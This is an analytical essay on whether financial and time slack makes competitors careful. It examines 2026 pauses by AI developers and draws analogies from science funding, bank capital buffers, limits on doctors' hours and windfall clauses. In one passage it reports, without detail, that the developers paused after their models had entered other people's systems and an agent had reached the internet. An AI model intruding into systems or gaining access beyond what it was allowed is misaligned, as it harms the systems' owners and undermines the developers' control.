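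The critic seems right about the change, but it may not have been a mistake. Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals would ignore a pause and if its presence at the frontier makes them safer. It is weaker if a pause would slow them down a little, as Gan's model suggests. The new wording also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, which outsiders can't easily check.

Anthropic later acted more cautiously than it had promised to. Since April its policy has said that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. When Amodei announced the November delay, he attributed it to a higher safety standard and described leads in the industry as short. A company may well accept a delay it knows will last six weeks but refuse to promise one that could last for years.

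### What developers say they lack

None of these developers said it skipped a precaution for lack of money. They wrote much more about time. Anthropic told investors that using AI in its own research might improve its models faster than it could develop matching safety measures. OpenAI had to move its research projects to more secure systems one by one. Staff were also scarce, since Anthropic found people for safety work partly by taking them off building new models.

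Their other complaint is that they can't rely on their rivals. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry over the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need partners. Altman agreed with the call for a slower pace and also promised to admit evaluators. Both companies thus offered rivals a better view of their work before either agreed to limit its speed.

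In the second part of the essay, which he published with the November delay, Amodei proposed laws that would let regulators stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or from training or using them internally. He also wanted limits on AI systems that improve themselves and measures to control the pace of development. These rules would bind Anthropic's competitors, while a delay by Anthropic alone cannot. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. Developers might take it as assurance that their rivals are taking precautions, but not that their rivals will wait if they delay.

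We can't take these statements entirely at face value, because "we would slow down if others did" sounds better than "we want to win". But the complaint about rivals matches what the companies did. They accepted delays of a few weeks on their own and asked for common rules before accepting longer ones.

### Why they stopped

Incidents fit the timing of the pauses best. OpenAI began its September pause on the day its agent reached the internet, and OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended risky work in the summer after their models had entered other people's systems. Both companies had been rich for some time before that, so slack alone can't explain the timing. It may still have mattered, since a company close to bankruptcy might have carried on after the same incident.

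We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether slack makes AI developers more careful. Suppose rich developers pause after 80% of serious incidents. If poor developers pause after only 20%, slack makes a large difference, and if they also pause after 80%, it makes none. We would expect the same behaviour from OpenAI and Anthropic in either case, because both are rich. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to see how a developer with little money, or one clearly behind, responded to a similar scare.

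Fear of regulators is also a plausible reason for the delays. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay without being asked, perhaps to show that it could govern itself. In October the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products, among other things, and in November the company announced its longest delay. But Anthropic's filing had disclosed a similar delay, possibly the same one, in October, so the demand may have had little to do with it.

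Reputation could also explain much of the pattern. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and it announced the November delay shortly after it began selling shares to the public. Its share price was up 8% that day, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. A share price can move for many reasons in one day. But if investors and customers reward visible caution, a delay hurts a developer less than it appears to, and the developer needs less slack to accept one. A developer seeking that reward would also favour delays that the public hears about over dull precautions that it doesn't.

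OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, and each may have found this easier because it could expect to lose less ground while the other was holding back too. Altman had also publicly backed a slower pace before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But each company had its own incident to deal with, and neither could know how long the other would wait. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* also suggests that Meta was speeding up while OpenAI was paused.

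We cannot distinguish between these explanations using a handful of self-reported cases. Most of the evidence comes from two companies, which chose what to disclose and what to call a pause. The companies had many of the same worries at the same time, so the cases are not independent. We also don't know how often a manager at either company considered a delay and decided against it.

A delay longer than the developer's lead would be much more informative than those in the table. The longest delay with a stated length is six weeks, though Anthropic may extend it, and the leading American developers are often a few months apart. A company that regards second place as failure could therefore have accepted every delay in the table without expecting to lose first place.

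## Rules and institutions that protect slack

A common rule of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic asked for could give every developer slack, but slack from a rule doesn't automatically make competitors careful. They may compete it away in ways the rule doesn't cover, or keep it and spend it on something other than care.

From 1937, New York City limited the number of cabs that could pick up passengers in the street and required each to have a permit called a medallion. The limit protected owners' profits, so buyers bid up the price of medallions, and in the early 2010s some sold for over $1 million. A driver who had borrowed most of that sum had little left after paying the lender, even though the limit still protected him from new competitors. Most of the gain had gone to earlier owners, and the limit did not require them to spend it on safety improvements such as better brakes.

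For any rule or institution that protects slack, we therefore need to ask who pays for the slack, what stops competitors from using it up, and what leads them to spend it on care.

### Scientists with time to fail

Suppose a biologist has an idea with a 20% chance of working within three years and a 60% chance within eight. If she needs results after three years to renew her grant, she has an 80% chance of losing it if she pursues the idea. A dull project that works 90% of the time is safer for her, even if the first idea would be worth ten times as much to medicine.

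The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, tries to remove this problem by funding people instead of projects. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly tolerant of early failure when deciding whether to renew them. Those it did not renew received reduced funding for two more years. Most of the Hughes scientists' colleagues relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. These grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for a project described in advance.

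Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared changes in the work of 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with changes in the work of 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the appointees'.

The appointees published 39% more papers than similar prize winners, and 96% more papers that were among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that received fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics changed more too, which suggests they used the time to explore.

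The appointees published 39% more papers, and about the same share of them flopped, so the extra flops alone don't show that they took more risks. The share that became major successes rose by roughly two-fifths. Still, if the institute had merely picked better scientists, we would expect a smaller share of flops, so the result is some evidence that the appointments changed what people worked on.

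This evidence isn't conclusive, because the institute's reviewers may have known which scientists were close to a breakthrough, while Azoulay and colleagues could match people only on their visible records. Appointees also gained money and prestige, which help to attract good students. A lottery among equally promising finalists would separate the effect of an appointment from that of the reviewers' selection, but it wouldn't separate the effect of time from that of money.

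The slack comes from the charity's endowment. No rival can bankrupt the institute for being patient, so its scientists can count on their funding. But another laboratory can still publish first, so a structural biologist with a five-year appointment may hurry if she thinks a rival is working on the same protein. Scientists also compete for the appointments, which may lead them to rush their earlier work.

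The institute attaches few conditions to the money once it has appointed someone. It directs the money mainly by choosing scientists who have already shown that they want to do original work and by judging the results later. This suggests that slack without a fixed purpose can work well if somebody can choose who receives it. However, the study measured originality and influence, not whether the appointees' results were more reliable, so it provides little evidence about whether slack makes scientists more careful.

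### Money that banks may draw down

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main economies, agrees on how much capital banks should have, and national governments then write these standards into their own rules.

The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets out a type of slack that owners can't easily take for themselves. A bank's best-quality capital must be at least 4.5% of its assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. On top of this it should keep a conservation buffer of 2.5%, making 7% in all. A bank with between 4.5% and 7% can carry on its business as normal, but it has to limit dividends, purchases of its own shares and discretionary bonuses. The limits get stricter as its capital falls:

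| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Most the bank may pay out if it earns 10 |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 0 |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 2 |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 4 |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 6 |
| Above 7% | No limit under this rule |

A bank that wants to pay out more can do so if it raises the extra amount from investors.

Under the rule, banks also shouldn't run down the buffer in normal times just to win market share, and supervisors can limit how long a bank stays below 7%. A bank that has used up its buffer may not pay large dividends to look strong. The Basel Committee points out that other banks might copy it, and all of them would then pay out money just when they needed to keep it. Shareholders and staff therefore pay for rebuilding the buffer, and borrowers may too if the bank charges more for its loans.

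National authorities can add a second buffer of up to 2.5% when lending is growing too fast. They give banks up to a year's notice before raising it but can lower it immediately in a crisis.

The pandemic of 2020 tested whether banks would use this slack. Suppose a bank has capital of 7.5 and risk-weighted assets of 100, then loses 1. The remaining 6.5 is still well above the minimum of 4.5, and the buffer exists to absorb such losses. But if the managers insist on keeping the capital ratio above 7% and can't raise new capital, they must reduce risk-weighted assets to about 93, probably by lending less.

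In *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic*, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2021) found that many banks behaved like these managers. Banks within 3 percentage points of their full capital requirement, including buffers, reduced lending to companies by 2.7 percentage points compared with other banks. Companies that relied on these banks for more than three-quarters of their borrowing borrowed 5.3% less than others, so they couldn't easily replace the lost loans elsewhere.

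American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2024) studied confidential loan records from the largest US banks. Banks that entered the pandemic with little room above their buffers cut the yearly growth of their commitments to smaller firms by about 10 percentage points more than other banks did. They made no such cut for their large, publicly traded customers.

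The small firms that lost credit had been profitable before the pandemic. This is evidence against the explanation that weak banks had weak customers, who wanted fewer loans or were less likely to repay them. Berrospide and colleagues also looked at firms whose credit lines expired at the height of the pandemic. The expiry dates had been fixed years earlier, so they had nothing to do with how badly a firm needed money in 2020. The banks with little room cut lending to these firms in particular, probably because refusing to renew a loan was easier than breaking a contract.

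The Basel Committee's own evaluation (2022) was more cautious, reporting only some indications that banks with more room lent more. The pandemic was also an unusual crisis, because governments guaranteed many loans and supported borrowers directly.

The banks may have avoided using their buffers, and they had reasons to. A bank that falls below 7% must limit payments to its shareholders and managers, and credit-rating agencies may downgrade it, which makes borrowing more expensive. No American bank went into its buffer during the pandemic. Managers seem to have treated 7%, or whatever their bank's full requirement was, as the minimum. A regulator would then count 3 percentage points of slack at a bank with 7.5%, while its managers would count only 0.5.

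Lowering the requirement worked better. European authorities freed more than €140 billion of capital in early 2020, and Couaillier and colleagues estimate that the banks that benefited lent 3.1% more as a result. One proposal is therefore to let authorities release more of the buffer in a crisis, although IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress* reported that regulators weren't sure any change was necessary.

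So a penalty can protect slack for a purpose and also discourage people from using it for that purpose. Whether this made banks less careful depends on whose interests we consider. Depositors were probably safer when a bank kept its capital and lent less, but a small company that lost its credit line was worse off. The buffer rule stops owners from taking the money, but it doesn't require the bank to spend it on either group.

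### Rested doctors with more patients

American hospitals have traditionally trained new doctors, called residents, on very long shifts. A hospital that sends its residents home to sleep has to pay someone else to cover the ward, and a resident who leaves early may look less committed than her colleagues. The organization that accredits training programmes therefore limited residents in all accredited programmes to an average of 80 hours a week from 2003, and first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch from 2011. A programme that breaks the limits can lose its accreditation, so a hospital can't safely gain an advantage by exhausting its residents.

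Researchers later tested the limits on shifts by randomly assigning programmes or hospital units to different schedules:

| Trial | Outcome | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilimoria and colleagues (2016), 117 surgical programmes | Patients who died or had serious complications | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Silber and colleagues (2019), 63 internal medicine programmes | Patients who died within 30 days | 12.5% | 12.2% |
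| Landrigan and colleagues (2020), 6 children's intensive care units | Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79 | 97 |

The first two trials found no clear benefit from shorter shifts, but they don't rule one out. In the internal medicine trial, death rates fell from the previous year by about 0.1 percentage points with longer shifts and about 0.5 with shorter ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers tested whether longer shifts were worse by a full percentage point, and could only just rule that out. A smaller difference could still mean several extra deaths per thousand patients.

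The shorter shifts also gave residents very little extra sleep. When Mathias Basner and colleagues measured sleep in the internal medicine trial, residents on shorter shifts slept 7.03 hours a day and those on flexible schedules slept 6.85, a difference of about 11 minutes. Both groups still had the 80-hour weekly limit. These trials therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if residents were much more rested, or if hospitals could make them work 100 hours a week.

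The children's hospitals made a bigger change by replacing shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16. Residents then made serious errors more often, but each also looked after more patients, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. Results also varied by hospital, and at one of the six, residents made fewer errors on the shorter schedule.

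An earlier trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2004) had the opposite result. A Boston hospital shortened the shifts of first-year doctors in intensive care and added another doctor to the rota. The first-year doctors made 36% more serious errors on the old schedule than on the new one. The trial took place in one hospital, so the comparison with the later trial is only suggestive, but the extra doctor may explain much of the difference in results.

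The rule gives residents rest by taking working hours away from the ward. Suppose four residents each work 80 hours, and their patients need 288 hours of attention. The residents are busy 90% of the time. If each works only 75 hours, they are busy 96% of the time. Under the earlier formula for a single clerk, the average wait would rise from 9 units to 24. The real effect should be smaller because doctors can share patients, but a hospital that shortens shifts without hiring anyone still gives residents more rest by leaving less spare time on the ward. Doctors on shorter shifts also hand over patients more often, and they may forget to pass something on.

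A limit on hours that applies to all competitors can also shift competition to something else, such as speed. From late 2017, most American truck drivers had to carry an electronic device that recorded their driving time. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents did not clearly fall. At small firms, more drivers committed offences such as speeding, possibly because they could no longer finish deliveries by driving for longer.

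Time off is hard to divert from its purpose, since an employer can't easily turn it into dividends. But the authority that limits working hours also has to decide who will do the remaining work. If it leaves that decision to the hospitals, patients and whoever is on duty may suffer.

### Giving away part of the prize

A competitor also gains slack, even without extra money or time, if it loses less by coming second. A promise to give away extreme profits, known as a windfall clause, had this effect in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of advanced AI. Bova and colleagues also used the race model to study when selfish firms would agree to such a clause.

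Suppose each firm promises to donate the whole prize. The winner and the losers then get the same thing, so nobody has a reason to cut corners, and every firm chooses complete safety. A firm's payoff depends on what it thinks of the causes that receive the money. Let d be 0 if the firm values the donations as much as winning the prize, and 1 if it thinks they are as bad as a disaster. Every firm then gets a payoff of 1 − d.

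Without the clause, suppose there are two firms with enmity of 0.5, the maximum capability is 2, and everybody's capability will be public during the race. The chance of a safe outcome is about 77%. A firm is equally likely to get 1 for winning or 0.5 for losing such a race, so its average payoff is

0.77 × 0.75 ≈ 0.58

It will sign if 1 − d is at least 0.58, which means that d can be at most 0.42. The same calculation for other races gives:

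| Number of firms | Enmity | Chance of disaster without the clause | Average payoff without the clause | Highest d at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Firms are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous, because they expect to gain so little from it otherwise. In the second row, a firm would sign even if it valued the donations somewhat less than a rival's victory.

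Those firms sign before they know who is ahead. If they already know, they may not need to give away the whole prize. Without a clause, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a rival, again with enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If d is 0.4, a promise to donate 87% of the prize is enough to make complete safety its best choice. Its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.65, and its rival's from 0.1 to 0.59. But a leader that is 0.5 ahead is already completely safe, so it could only lose by signing.

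Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm can stay out and enjoy the safer race at the others' expense. But any one firm can block the agreement, and the last to sign might demand better terms. The firms also have to agree on causes they all value, which may be hard for companies from rival countries.

The biggest difficulty is getting the winner to pay. Firms in the model rarely want to leave the clause when they find out who is ahead, and Bova and colleagues conclude that the clause is highly credible. But this only concerns what firms want during the race. In the example with a lead of 0.1, a leader that wins safely gets 0.65 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a sufficiently powerful winner could disrupt attempts to enforce the promise in court. If its rivals expect this, they will race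 as hard as before.

A company may also change its promise before any payment is due. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any profit beyond investors' caps going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of them, with a right to more if the company's value rose enough. The non-profit may still do very well, but investors now share in profits that OpenAI had promised to the non-profit. Investors may also be reluctant to finance a company that will give away its profits above a limit.

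A windfall clause directs the prize to a purpose but leaves competitors free to use their slack as they like. It therefore does little for safety if they expect outsiders to suffer most of the damage, or if they race mainly for fame or power, which they can't donate.

### When rivals agree to compete less

Competition law often forbids competitors from agreeing to slow down to give themselves more slack. Until the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States banned its members from competing on price for a project, arguing that cheap bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

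Rivals can also agree to be less careful. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than European law required, but they agreed not to compete by using it fully. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Without the agreement, competition would probably have made the companies more careful.

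Competition authorities might also scrutinize a windfall clause, because it makes winning less valuable to every competitor at once. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled that two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had broken the law by agreeing to set prices together and pool their profits. The next year, Congress passed a law that allowed some newspapers to make such agreements when one of them was failing. A court might be more lenient toward a windfall clause, because it sends the money to good causes instead of to rivals and doesn't fix any prices.

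A legislature can allow competitors to hold back together, or require them to. Regulators, for example, set the buffers that banks must hold and check that banks comply, so the buffers don't depend on a private agreement between banks. Customers could still be harmed, since the companies in an industry will try to influence the rules. But outsiders can at least ask whether the companies are giving up speed or only avoiding competition.

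Even a well-designed rule may benefit existing competitors. Large hospitals can usually find cover for a tired doctor more easily than small ones can. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute mostly chooses scientists who have already done well, which may leave less help for those who never had the time to do so. If a windfall clause requires every competitor to sign, the firms that have signed will have a reason to keep new ones out.

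A rule can gradually lose its effect when some competitors don't have to follow it. After the financial crisis, American banks faced stricter rules, and lenders that didn't take deposits gained a larger share of the country's home loans. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018) estimated that this share nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and that regulation explained about 60% of the growth. The change was more sudden for owners of New York's taxi permits, called medallions. Uber's drivers didn't need them, and within a few years medallions had lost most of their value, while many owners still owed money they had borrowed to buy them.

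In both markets the insiders still had some customers, but in a race an outsider may take the whole prize. A limit on three AI developers gives them little slack if a fourth is a month behind and not bound by it. A rule that covers anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model would be harder to escape than one that covers named companies, although a government can enforce it only on developers within its reach.
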